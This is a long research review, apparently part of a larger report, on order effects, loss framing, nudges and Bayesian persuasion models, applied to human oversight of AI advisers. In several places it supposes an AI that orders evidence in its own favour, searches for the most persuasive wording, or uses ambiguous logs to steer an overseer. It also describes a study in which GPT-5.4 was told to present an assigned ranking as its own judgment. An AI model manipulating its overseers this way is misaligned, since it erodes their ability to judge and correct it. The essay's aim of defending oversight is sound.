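As Qiao and Lagnado explain, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted an advantage for the first item in short, simple tasks where people judge only at the end, and for the last item when people judge step by step or the material is complex. *Number averaging behavior* supports the first prediction. In these two experiments from 1970, people saw a series of numbers and guessed the average at the end, and the early numbers had more weight. Qiao and Lagnado's results count against the prediction for complex material, because people who judged a fairly complex case in whole sets showed no order effect.

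An early number can also act as an anchor, a figure that people's later estimates stay too close to. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) compared people who saw an anchor before the relevant information with people who saw it afterwards. On a scale from 0 (equal to the anchor) to 1 (equal to the truth), estimates averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterwards, so seeing the anchor first gave it a stronger effect. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.52, but its published averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.8.

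*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* gives one explanation of how a first impression could last. It describes a person who is unsure what to believe and so considers several starting beliefs. The person discards some of them after seeing the first evidence, and later evidence cannot bring them back. The person updates each remaining belief exactly by Bayes' rule, but the early evidence has an extra effect because it also determines which beliefs remain.

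People can also protect a first impression by explaining away later information. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman describes research with officers who operate Patriot air defence missiles. Experienced officers, alone or in pairs, could reach different conclusions about an aircraft when they received the same information in a different order. They gave more weight to the first items if they could explain away the latest one, and otherwise gave more weight to the latest.

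### Candidates on a ballot

The first item also has an advantage because some people stop looking early, and the best evidence of this outside the laboratory comes from elections. Before each election, California draws the letters of the alphabet at random and lists candidates for local office in that order. The draw takes place after candidates have registered, so their positions depend only on chance and voters can learn nothing about them from the order. Some ballots elsewhere list candidates by seniority, so the order does give voters information.

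Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, analysed 23,000 Californian contests from 1996 to 2023, with more than 85,000 candidates. Appearing first on the ballot added an average of 1.51 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote. The advantage was close to zero in elections for mayor and reached 4 points for obscure posts such as public finance officer. It was largest for the offices people searched for least on Google. On ballots with five or more names, the last candidate also had an advantage, about half as large as the first candidate's.

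The pattern suggests that some voters read down the list and choose the first candidate who seems qualified. California ballots state each candidate's occupation, and the bonus for being listed first was about three times as large for incumbents as for other candidates. In races without an incumbent, the bonus was two to four times as large for candidates with relevant experience, such as teachers running for a school board, as for those without it.

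A point and a half of the vote can decide a close race. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) found that across 29,076 local elections, being listed first raised a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine percentage points and a white man's by just under two and a half. The data came from the same Californian archive, so these results are not an independent confirmation. In an earlier study of Californian councils and school boards, described by Kellogg Insight, Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant estimated that one election in ten went to the first-listed candidate purely because of the position.

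Some estimates for single contests are much larger. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, one study found that George W. Bush gained almost 10 points in California in 2000 from appearing first instead of last, compared with just under two points in other states. Such a large effect for a famous candidate is inconsistent with most of the evidence. The Center for Civic Design (2025), which advises election officials, also concludes from studies in California and Ohio that order matters most for lesser-known candidates.

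Asking voters to rank the candidates may weaken the effect, because they have to look beyond the first acceptable name. *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates* examined such elections from 2022 and found that voters seemed less influenced by a candidate's position on the ballot. The layout could still influence them, because some voters filled in the grid of names and ranks in a geometric pattern.

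### Search results and warnings

In experiments by the psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues, the order of search results changed how many undecided voters supported a candidate. Participants researched two candidates on a mock search engine. They could all open the same web pages, and only the ranking differed. In a 2017 replication, a ranking that favoured one candidate increased the number of that candidate's supporters by 39%, close to the 37% in an earlier experiment. If half of the participants had supported the candidate before searching, a 39% increase would mean that about 70% did afterwards.

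This effect is much larger than that of ballot order. The participants knew little about the candidates and had no other source of information, and the ranking influenced which pages they read. They could open any page, but those who opened only the top few read a one-sided selection.

A simple warning that the ranking was biased reduced the increase from 39% to 22%, and a more detailed one reduced it to 14%. People who saw the warnings spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only a ranking that alternated between pages favouring each candidate eliminated the effect.

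Moving one item on a page has a much smaller effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. Seeing a summary moved attitudes towards its position by a d of about 0.25 compared with seeing none. Placing the summary at the top instead of the middle added a d of 0.17 when it stressed harms and 0.10 when it stressed benefits, though the effect for benefits was not statistically significant on its own. Placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

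Doctors in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices* (2007) likewise changed their estimates more readily than their decisions. Those who saw a low anchor put the chance that a patient had a blood clot in the lung at 23%, and those who saw a high one put it at 53%, yet the two groups chose similar treatments. Making the doctors accountable for their judgments did not reduce the anchor's effect on their estimates. A shift in an estimate changes the choice only if it crosses the threshold for treatment, so a shift of 5 points in one case may affect treatment more than a shift of 30 points in another.

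Changing the order seems to work better than warning people about it. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) describes an experiment with displays designed to reduce bias. The order effect disappeared when one display reordered the documents to counteract the original sequence, but it remained when people used a display designed to counter anchoring.

California's lottery leaves the advantage of first place intact but stops the same candidates from getting it every time. An AI that arranges the evidence for its own recommendation could put the favourable items in the strongest position every time. A supervisor could have a separate program shuffle the items, although a shuffled file is harder to follow. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite research by Pennington and Hastie in which mock jurors were more confident in their conclusions when the evidence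 followed the order of a story. A supervisor who wants to keep the original arrangement can read the underlying record before the AI's summary. In the shopping experiment, the summary moved attitudes less than half as far when people read the reviews first.

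## Bonuses framed as losses: how large the effect is outside the laboratory

Apart from those on elections, most of the experiments so far asked people about imaginary diseases, patients and products. Researchers have also tested framing on real pay. An employer can promise a worker a $10 bonus, to be paid on Friday if the worker meets a weekly target, or hand over the $10 on Monday and take it back on Friday if the worker misses the target. Either way, the worker ends the week with the $10 only if the target is met. Economists call the second arrangement a loss-framed contract.

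The two arrangements differ slightly because a worker paid on Monday holds the money for longer. At 5% interest a year, a week's use of $10 is worth only a cent, but early payment could matter to someone with a bill due on Tuesday. A worker who spends the money and then fails also has to find another $10. Some experimenters avoid these differences by paying everyone at the end and changing only the words, telling some workers that they will earn the bonus if they succeed and others that they will lose it if they fail.

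Prospect theory predicts that people will work harder under the loss-framed contract. They treat the $10 as already theirs, and loss aversion makes losing it feel worse than failing to win it.

### Laboratory and workplace

*A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) pooled 26 experiments that randomly assigned people to gain-framed or loss-framed contracts. People produced more under the loss-framed contract in 21 of them. The average increase was 0.16 standard deviations, but it depended heavily on the setting.

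| Setting | Average gain (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Median number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.56 | 114 |
| In between ("lab-in-the-field") | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 | 120 |
| Field | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 236 |

The average gain was 0.24 in experiments that paid workers in advance and 0.08 in those that changed only the wording. This difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for wording alone runs from −0.02 to 0.17, so the wording may have no effect on output.

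The gap between laboratory and field may exist because students who work for an experimenter for half an hour respond to framing in a way that factory workers and car dealers do not. Or the laboratory average may be too high because researchers did not publish disappointing results. Ferraro and Tracy ran a larger laboratory experiment to help distinguish between these explanations.

In one experiment, 268 students at Georgia State University counted the ones in grids of zeros and ones, in four-minute rounds. In one round, they earned 25 cents for each correct grid, up to 100 grids. In another, they received $25 in cash at the start and gave back 25 cents for each grid short of 100. Nobody completed more than 50 grids, so the same work earned the same pay in both rounds. Students held the advance for only a few minutes. They could take short paid breaks, since people in real jobs do not work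 every second.

Students completed 29.3 grids on average under the gain-framed contract and 30.2 under the loss-framed one, an increase of 3%, or 0.12 standard deviations. On the value curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, one more grid would have been worth about twice as much to a student avoiding a loss as to one earning a gain. Many students may already have been working about as fast as they could, which would leave little room for the extra incentive to raise their output. Ferraro and Tracy had dropped two sessions that ran with too few staff, and including those sessions would cut the difference from 0.9 grids to 0.7.

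The result favours the second explanation. A laboratory experiment with more people than usual produced an effect much closer to the one in real workplaces.

After working under both contracts, the students chose one for a final round. Two thirds chose the gain-framed contract, 22% chose the loss-framed one, and the rest had no preference. The 58 who chose the loss-framed contract had completed about 3.5 more grids under it than under the gain-framed one, while the others' output had barely changed. Those 58 had done worse than everyone else under the gain-framed contract, and the loss frame only raised their output to the others' level. Ferraro and Tracy suggest that the loss-framed contract may help less productive workers commit to working.

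But the students chose a contract after seeing how each round had gone. A student who happened to have a bad round under the gain-framed contract would show this pattern, and might then pick the loss-framed one because it had paid better. The experiment therefore cannot establish that only one type of person responds to loss framing.

### How a small effect becomes a large average

Publication bias inflates published effects because null findings stay unpublished, and the inflation is greatest when samples are small. Suppose a frame has a true effect of d = 0.12 and 100 teams test it, each with 57 people per group, about the usual size in the laboratory experiments on contracts. With groups that size, chance typically moves an estimate by 0.19 in either direction. An estimate has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so only teams that overestimate the effect at least threefold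 can get a significant result.

| People in each group | Smallest significant d | Teams out of 100 that reach it | Average d among those teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.37 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 48 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.12 |

If only the nine successful small teams publish, a reader who averages their papers will conclude that the effect is nearly four times its true size, even if all nine teams did honest work.

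In the research on contracts, Ferraro and Tracy's laboratory average depends heavily on two experiments that researchers do not usually cite. One appeared deep in a British government report, and the other in a paper mainly about cheating. Without them, the average would have been 0.52 instead of 0.33.

A common correction, called trim-and-fill, assumes that small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect. If small studies with weak results seem to be missing, the method adds imaginary ones until the scatter is even and recalculates the average. This reduces the average for the laboratory experiments on contracts from 0.33 to 0.02, the same as the average for the field experiments.

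### Moral judgments, politics and cheating

Trim-and-fill can also remove too much. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They counted decisions about other people's lives as moral judgments, so more than four fifths of their results came from the disease problem or a variant of it. When different groups saw the two frames, the average effect was d = 0.50. Trim-and-fill added 93 imaginary results and reduced the average to 0.22. For a choice that would otherwise divide people evenly, this reduces the difference between the frames from about 22 percentage points to about 10.

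McDonald and colleagues had good reason to suspect bias, because many results lay just at the threshold of statistical significance. But the best independent evidence on the disease problem comes from the Many Labs project, which reported the result from every sample and found a d of 0.60. That is close to the uncorrected average of 0.55 for the original version of the problem in McDonald's collection, so the corrected figure is probably too low for this problem. Trim-and-fill treats any lopsided scatter as a sign of missing studies, but small studies can also find larger effects because they use different tasks or people. For contracts, however, the field experiments support the correction.

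Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small when people met competing frames, as they usually do in public debate. Most political frames are emphasis frames, though, so new content may explain some of the change in attitudes.

Loss framing might still affect how honestly people report their work, even if it hardly affects how hard they work. Several earlier experiments found that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to win the same amount, including one by Grolleau and colleagues that researchers on contracts tend to overlook. Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, tested for this effect in seven online studies with 3,803 people.

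In one study, participants had two minutes to answer 15 logic questions. Some would gain 50 cents for each right answer, and others would lose 50 cents of an initial sum for each wrong one. Those who marked their own work claimed an average of 6.05 right answers under the gain frame and 5.98 under the loss frame, while those whose answers the researchers checked averaged only 1.9. People evidently cheated a great deal, and about equally under both frames. In another study, raising the stake from 20 cents to $5 made no significant difference to the effect of the frame. Across all seven studies, the framing effect was d = 0.004, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.061 to 0.069.

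A weak aversion to small losses could explain this. In one of the studies, 80% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing about 50 cents, which a loss-averse person would refuse. If people do not much mind losing such sums, describing their pay as a loss should not change their honesty or effort. The disease problem may have held up better because its reversal does not depend on loss aversion. However, Zeif and Yechiam point out that their participants had done nothing to earn the money they stood to lose. People may mind more about losing money they have earned.

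### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge changes how a choice is presented while forbidding no option and leaving the financial incentives almost unchanged. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications on nudging and found an average effect of d = 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias, first using all the results and then only the most precise result from each study.

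| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

*Nudging to move* describes a classification in which "information" includes rewording a message and "structure" includes changing what happens if people do nothing. Information, the first row, is therefore the closest to framing, but it also covers simpler texts, feedback and reports of what other people do. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect for information, but their evidence for structure was inconclusive.

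Data Colada objected to pooling such different studies at all. One "nudge" in the collection was a cafeteria serving larger portions on some days, which changes the facts and not just their presentation. Maier and colleagues had themselves noted that some nudges might work even if the average one does not.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction models assume the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. If the middle of the curve is near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Only 9% of the published results are negative, so under this assumption many failures must have gone unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had effects slightly above zero, a few had large effects and hardly any backfired, so the data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

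This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 0.04. Replication Index's alternative is less convincing because it averages only the nudges with positive true effects, which gives 0.26 on the model that Maier and colleagues used. Any wide spread of effects would produce a similar number. If half of all nudges helped and half did equal harm, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the helpful half would still average 0.24.

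Collecting every trial, published or not, avoids these assumptions. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for government agencies. Their 126 trials covered 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. These figures convert to d values of roughly 0.05 and 0.23.

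DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), they reported a median group size of 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones. They also estimated that researchers write up and publish only about one in ten academic trials without a significant result. At that rate, the 100 small teams in the invented example would produce a published average of 0.27, more than twice the true effect.

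Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people in person, while the government units mainly sent letters and emails. *Scaling Nudges* adds that effects are smaller among people who were already unlikely to act and when researchers measure outcomes broadly. For example, a letter might persuade people to get vaccinated at one clinic instead of another, which raises that clinic's figures but not the total number of people vaccinated.

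Few of the government trials tested framing alone. Their letters typically combined simpler language, reminders and comparisons with other people, so the 1.4 points do not measure the effect of rewording the same facts.

### Defaults

DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default, the option people get if they do nothing. A default may suggest a recommendation, as wording does, but it also changes the effort each option takes and decides the outcome for anyone who never reads the question.

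Defaults can have large effects on real decisions. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of car insurance in two American states. Drivers in Pennsylvania had the right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra for that right, and 20% did. The comparison was not randomized, but other differences between the states seem unlikely to explain the whole 55-point gap.

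Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated an experiment on organ donation with 1,920 Americans online. Participants imagined moving to a new state and registering there. When the form had "yes" already selected, 73.5% agreed to be donors, compared with 62.5% when it had "no" selected. The original experiment found 82% and 42%. The default effect was 11 points (d of about 0.28) instead of 40, which is still substantial for a one-click difference in a hypothetical choice.

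The same participants were then asked whether they would like to hear about future health surveys. They answered "yes" or "no" to a statement below the question, either "Notify me about more health surveys" or "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys". By their answers, 92% agreed to be contacted under the first wording and 29% under the second, which would be one of the largest framing effects on record. The effect reversed when half the participants answered a similar pair of statements about receiving information on organ donation, with 25% agreeing under the positive wording and 65% under the negative.

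For the surveys, most people answered "yes" to both statements, 92% to the first and 71% to the second. For the organ donation material, most answered "no" to both, 75% and 65%. Many people probably answered the question above and overlooked the "NOT" in the statement. If so, the wording left their preferences unchanged but caused the form to record the opposite.

Telling people about a nudge may not protect them from it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people are about as susceptible when a nudge is disclosed as when it isn't, and that deliberating instead of deciding automatically makes little difference. Whether they already wanted the option matters more.

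### Effects with real consequences

Loss-framed pay has almost no average effect in real workplaces, and a gain above 0.07 standard deviations is unlikely, given the confidence interval. Government letters and being listed first on a ballot each change about 1.5 decisions in 100. The government figure includes more than framing, and neither figure comes from people who had studied all the facts. Defaults are the clearest exception to these small effects. They can change tens of decisions in 100 when many people leave a form unchanged.

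The size of the framing effect outside the laboratory is harder to estimate for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. The effect occurs with small real payments, but there is little evidence from decisions with serious consequences. DeKay's ten-point shift for complete descriptions remains the best estimate.

The results for pay and cheating are therefore only partly reassuring about oversight. A factory worker's output depends on weeks of effort, long after the worker has read the contract, whereas a supervisor who approves or rejects an AI's proposals makes a separate judgment each time, often soon after reading the AI's description. Amsalem and Zoizner's contrast between attitudes and behaviour is also less reassuring here, because the supervisor can act on an opinion just by clicking a button.

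These averages also describe frames that researchers chose in advance, including many that failed. An adviser who can test several frames and keep the best one will do better than average, and an average near zero doesn't limit how much better. Replication Index reports that the effects in Maier's model have a standard deviation of about 0.3 around their mean of 0.04. If ten frames for a single decision varied that much, the best of them would have an expected effect of about 0.5. That figure is likely too high, because ten ways of wording the same facts probably vary less than nudges as different as letters and cafeteria portions.

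## A formal model of an adviser that searches for persuasive wording

How much an adviser gains by searching for the best wording depends on how strongly wording affects people and on what they already know. Economists have models that separate these two factors. The simplest starts with a listener whom wording cannot affect.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants only the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows how the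 investigation was designed and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of guilt.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imprecise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees a result pointing to guilt puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts, because in this model an indifferent judge sides with the prosecutor. The conviction rate is 60%, although the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

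Under Bayes' rule, the judge's estimated probability of guilt must average 0.3 across all cases, however the prosecutor investigates. The judge convicts only when that estimate is at least 0.5, so no honest investigation can lead to convictions in more than 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of cases.

The prosecutor gains because the verdict stays the same when the judge's belief falls from 0.3 to 0 but changes when it rises to 0.5. The result also depends on the prosecutor being committed to disclosing unwelcome findings. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is roughly true in some real settings, such as drug trials that companies must register in advance. They also prove that a sender who cannot commit in this way can do no better, so no way of communicating with this judge can produce a conviction rate above 60%.

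The prosecutor gains only by keeping the judge partly ignorant. If the judge sees the truth in every case, the conviction rate is 30% whatever the prosecutor says.

### Wording that shifts the starting belief

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to this model. The sender chooses a wording before learning the facts of the particular case. The wording shifts the receiver's starting belief, and the receiver updates correctly from there. The paper's main example is a clothing brand that uses one slogan for a whole range but offers different discounts on different products. The slogan carries no information about any one product because it is the same for all of them. If the sender instead matched the wording to the facts, the wording would be evidence, as when a friend calls only the leaner packages of beef "lean".

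Suppose the prosecutor's opening speech raises the judge's starting belief that a defendant is guilty from 0.3 to 0.4, although 30% of defendants are still guilty. The prosecutor can now use a less precise investigation, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for two in three innocent ones. The judge expects it to point to 40 guilty and 40 innocent people in every hundred defendants, so the judge believes half of the people it points to are guilty and convicts them all. In fact it points to 30 guilty people and about 47 innocent ones. The conviction rate rises to 77%, and only 39% of the people convicted are guilty.

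The table gives conviction rates for other starting beliefs, calculated in the same way. The true share of guilty defendants is always 30%.

| Judge's starting belief | Prosecutor redesigns the investigation | Investigation stays as it was | Judge sees the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 59% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.40 | 77% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 60% | 30% |

If the investigation stays the same, a speech that lifts the judge's belief to 0.4 does not raise the conviction rate, because the judge was already convicting everyone the investigation implicated. But a judge who started at 0.29 would convict nobody, so a speech that raised this judge's belief by one percentage point, to 0.3, would raise the rate from 0 to 60%. If the speech lifts the belief to 0.5, the prosecutor can redesign the investigation to reveal nothing, and the judge convicts everyone. In the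 last column the speech has no effect, because conclusive evidence overrides any starting belief short of certainty.

Dütting and colleagues prove that when the sender can choose the wording but not the disclosure rule, such jumps occur for almost all preferences of the sender and receiver, provided that at least one message is possible whatever the truth is. The sender can therefore lose the whole gain by making a small error in predicting how a wording will affect the receiver. Finding the best starting belief to aim for is NP-hard even if the sender knows exactly what belief each wording produces, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

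A sender who controls both wording and disclosure has an easier task. The best achievable payoff then changes smoothly with the receiver's starting belief, so small prediction errors reduce the payoff only slightly if the sender leaves a margin for them. Dütting and colleagues also give a method that finds a nearly optimal combination of wording and disclosure much faster than testing every combination.

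The hardness result offers an overseer little protection, though. It concerns problems with many possible states, messages and actions, whereas an overseer often only approves or rejects. And an adviser with a list of fifty wordings can evaluate each one. The sensitivity to error matters more, because an adviser that cannot control what the overseer sees has to predict the overseer's reaction accurately, but it can learn from its mistakes over thousands of decisions.

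### What the language models found

Dütting and colleagues then had language models search for persuasive wording. They invented a mountaineering brand called Himalaya that wanted to sell outerwear to fashion-conscious shoppers. In each round, a language model wrote a slogan of up to ten words and a product description of up to a hundred. GPT-5.2, playing the part of a typical shopper, estimated how likely that shopper would think it was that the clothes were stylish and durable. A conventional program calculated the brand's best discount policy for a shopper with those beliefs and the resulting payoff. Another language model marked the text down for false claims. The first model then received the score and tried again.

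The search started from the outdoor company Patagonia's real slogan and description for a product range. Both writer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, found wordings that scored higher. Claude made bolder changes from round to round and ended with the better score, for a text headed "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." Neither model reached the score that would be possible if words could produce every possible belief.

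The search used language models in place of human receivers throughout. To check the simulated beliefs, the researchers had 55 people read the Patagonia text and judge, for every pair of product kinds, which was more likely. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the beliefs that best fitted these answers. The check covered only the starting text. Because the search keeps the wording with the highest predicted effect, it tends to favor wording whose effect is overestimated, so the winning slogans might work less well on people than on the simulated shopper.

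The wordings also differed in content. The instructions allowed the writer to leave facts out, and the fact-checking model did not penalise omissions. Claude's winning description omits the waterproofing that is central to Patagonia's and includes "clean lines" and brunch. The experiment shows that language models can search for persuasive emphasis without human involvement, but it does not measure how much their wording could sway a reader who already had the full specifications.

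### Interpreting data that both sides can see

A sender can also persuade without any advantage in information. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, describe a sender and receiver who see exactly the same data. The sender offers an interpretation, meaning a claim about how likely the data would be under each possible state of the world. The receiver already has a default interpretation and switches to the sender's if it fits at least as well:

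probability of the data under the sender's interpretation ≥ probability of the data under the default

Both probabilities are averages over the receiver's beliefs before seeing the data. After switching to the new interpretation, the receiver updates by Bayes' rule as though that interpretation were certain.

In their example, an investor judges an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and assumes that the rate never changes. The investor's estimate of the chance that the next company succeeds is then (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2), which is 4/7, or 57%. A promoter argues that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If the investor accepts this, the estimate rises to 4/5, or 80%.

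The promoter's story fits the data better. If the rate never changed, the probability of exactly this sequence is 1/60, or 1.7%. If it changed after the second company, the probability is 1/3 for two failures times 1/4 for three successes, which is 1/12, or 8.3%. The investor therefore adopts the story, although Schwartzstein and Sunderam stipulate that the rate was constant. The investor's estimate ends up 23 percentage points too high, even though the investor had all the data and the correct interpretation.

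The investor's mistake is to ignore that the promoter chose the story after seeing the results. The change could have come at any of four points, and the promoter picked the one that suited the record. If the investor had assigned in advance a 90% chance to no change and a 2.5% chance to a change at each of the four points, Bayes' rule would have put the chance of success at 61%.

The adoption rule also limits the sender. An interpretation on which the data point strongly to something rare makes the data themselves rare, so it fits badly. The highest probability that a sender can get the receiver to give any claim is:

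receiver's prior probability of the claim ÷ probability of the data under the default

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a broker who wants a client, Pat, to invest in a fund. Pat thinks that 20% of such funds are good, and that high returns last year are 75% likely for a good fund and 25% likely for a bad one. This fund had high returns, which Pat would have expected with probability 0.35. By default, Pat now thinks the fund is 43% likely to be good, but will invest only if that probability is at least 50%. By offering a different interpretation of the returns, the broker can raise it to at most 0.2 ÷ 0.35 = 57%, which is enough. If Pat had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the maximum would have been 33%, and no interpretation of the returns could have persuaded Pat to invest.

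The ceiling is higher when the data surprise the receiver, because a default reading that explains them poorly is easy to improve on. More data can therefore help the sender when they are open to interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that extra data with only one accepted reading eventually make a false belief impossible to induce. But with enough ambiguous data, and a receiver willing to consider any reading, the sender can induce any belief that the clear data do not rule out. An overseer given a complete but confusing log of an AI's actions might therefore be easier to steer than one given a short, clear log.

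Adding a rival adviser does not necessarily bring the receiver closer to the truth. The interpretations that fit best are those that make the data unsurprising, and these leave the receiver's prior belief unchanged. Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to a jury that hears both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. If all the evidence is open to interpretation, the jury learns nothing from it and reaches the same verdict it would have reached with no evidence.

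Receivers in this model are naive, in that they do not come up with their own interpretations or discount a story because the teller has something to gain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider receivers who require a story to fit the data better when the sender is biased. These receivers can still be misled, and they may respond less to all data, including data that would have helped them.

The adoption rule has some experimental support. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, gave participants a signal and two conflicting accounts of how it might have arisen. A random draw had determined which account was true. Participants were also told what to conclude under each account, so they only had to weigh the two. About a third of the answers relied entirely on the account that fitted the signal best, and only 8% followed Bayes' rule. Another 12% relied entirely on the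 account that fitted worst, which Aina and Schneider mostly attribute to mistakes in identifying which account fitted better. Relying on the best-fitting account was still the most common response when a third account gave the correct Bayesian answer.

Some participants answered the same problem after different signals. In half of these cases, their belief moved in the same direction whichever signal they saw. This violates Bayes' rule, because the beliefs a person could hold after seeing a signal must average out to the prior. This requirement limits Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor to a 60% conviction rate, so a sender who supplies conflicting interpretations to people like these could exceed that rate. However, nobody in the experiment was trying to persuade anyone, and people may be warier of an interpretation from an interested party.

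### Where presentation has room to work

The model by Dütting and colleagues lets one calculate which decisions a wording will change when both sides have the same evidence. If a speech raises the judge's starting belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.4, it multiplies the odds of guilt by about 1.56. Bayes' rule updates odds by multiplication, so they stay 1.56 times too high however much evidence follows. The speech therefore changes the verdict only when the judge would otherwise have put the probability of guilt between 39% and 50%. If five cases in a hundred fall in that range, the speech produces five extra convictions. In the other 95, the judge overestimates the odds of guilt but reaches the same verdict.

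Presentation can thus change the choice only where the shared facts leave some doubt and the receiver is near the threshold for acting. The same calculation applies to a cautious overseer who approves an AI's action only if it is at least 99% likely to be safe. A wording that multiplies the odds of safety by 1.56 wins approval for actions that are between 98.5% and 99% likely to be safe, given the facts. Each of these mistakes is small, since the overseer accepts a risk of up to 1.5% instead of 1%. But the mistakes all favour the adviser, and many actions may fall in that range.

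This conclusion assumes that the receiver has taken in the evidence and interpreted it correctly. The students in Milan who added up overlapping death figures could see every number but still misunderstood them. If an overseer only skims the file, the doubt that matters is the doubt they still have after skimming it.

The calculation also assumes that wording affects beliefs but not values. Dütting and colleagues cite an experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues in which the name of a game changed how people played it, apparently by changing what they expected others to do. That explanation fits the disease problem less well, because the participants already had exact probabilities. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) presents a model in which a sender's information changes the receiver's attitude to risk. Such an influence could move the threshold. If the evidence puts the probability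 of guilt at 45%, a speech that made the judge willing to convict at 40% would change the verdict even though the judge's belief remained accurate. And if wording changes how much someone likes an outcome, it can influence even a person who is certain of the facts, like the student who refused the "25% fat" beef knowing what was in it.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model weakens the conclusion in another way, because the receiver may be unsure what the facts mean. The entrepreneur's record was complete and undisputed, yet the promoter moved the investor from 57% to 80%. An overseer could refuse to hear any interpretation from the AI, but would then miss some that could help. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of an interpretation into what the receiver would gain by replacing the default with the truth and what the receiver loses because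 the sender's version departs from the truth. A slanted interpretation can therefore still be an improvement when the overseer's own reading of the data is poor. The overseer would give up less by writing down, before hearing the AI's account, which patterns in the data would count as evidence and how strongly.

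## An AI stock adviser arguing from evidence the user can see

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's hypothetical example, a promoter could sway an investor who had the whole record. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, put real people in a similar position. They recruited 240 Americans who had invested in shares before and asked them to rank three companies as long-term investments. Each participant then talked to an AI that argued for a particular ranking, using only evidence the participant could also see, and ranked the companies again. The researchers preregistered their design and analysis.

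The companies were real drug manufacturers with their names removed. Each company's card showed its share price, a chart of past prices and nine standard financial figures. The back of the card gave one argument for investing and one against. The researchers picked companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order, and participants' first rankings included all six possible orders.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The software assigned it one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of the participant's choice, and instructed it to present that ranking as its own judgment. It opened with the full ranking, stressing the strengths of any company it placed higher than the participant had, and the main risk of the participant's favourite. It then supported its top choice with figures. Next it compared the first company with the second and the second with the third, each time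 conceding a strength of the lower one. It finished by restating the ranking in terms of finances, growth and risk, and then in one line per company. Its instructions were to remind participants that the decision was theirs and never to ask them to change their ranking. The cards stayed available throughout.

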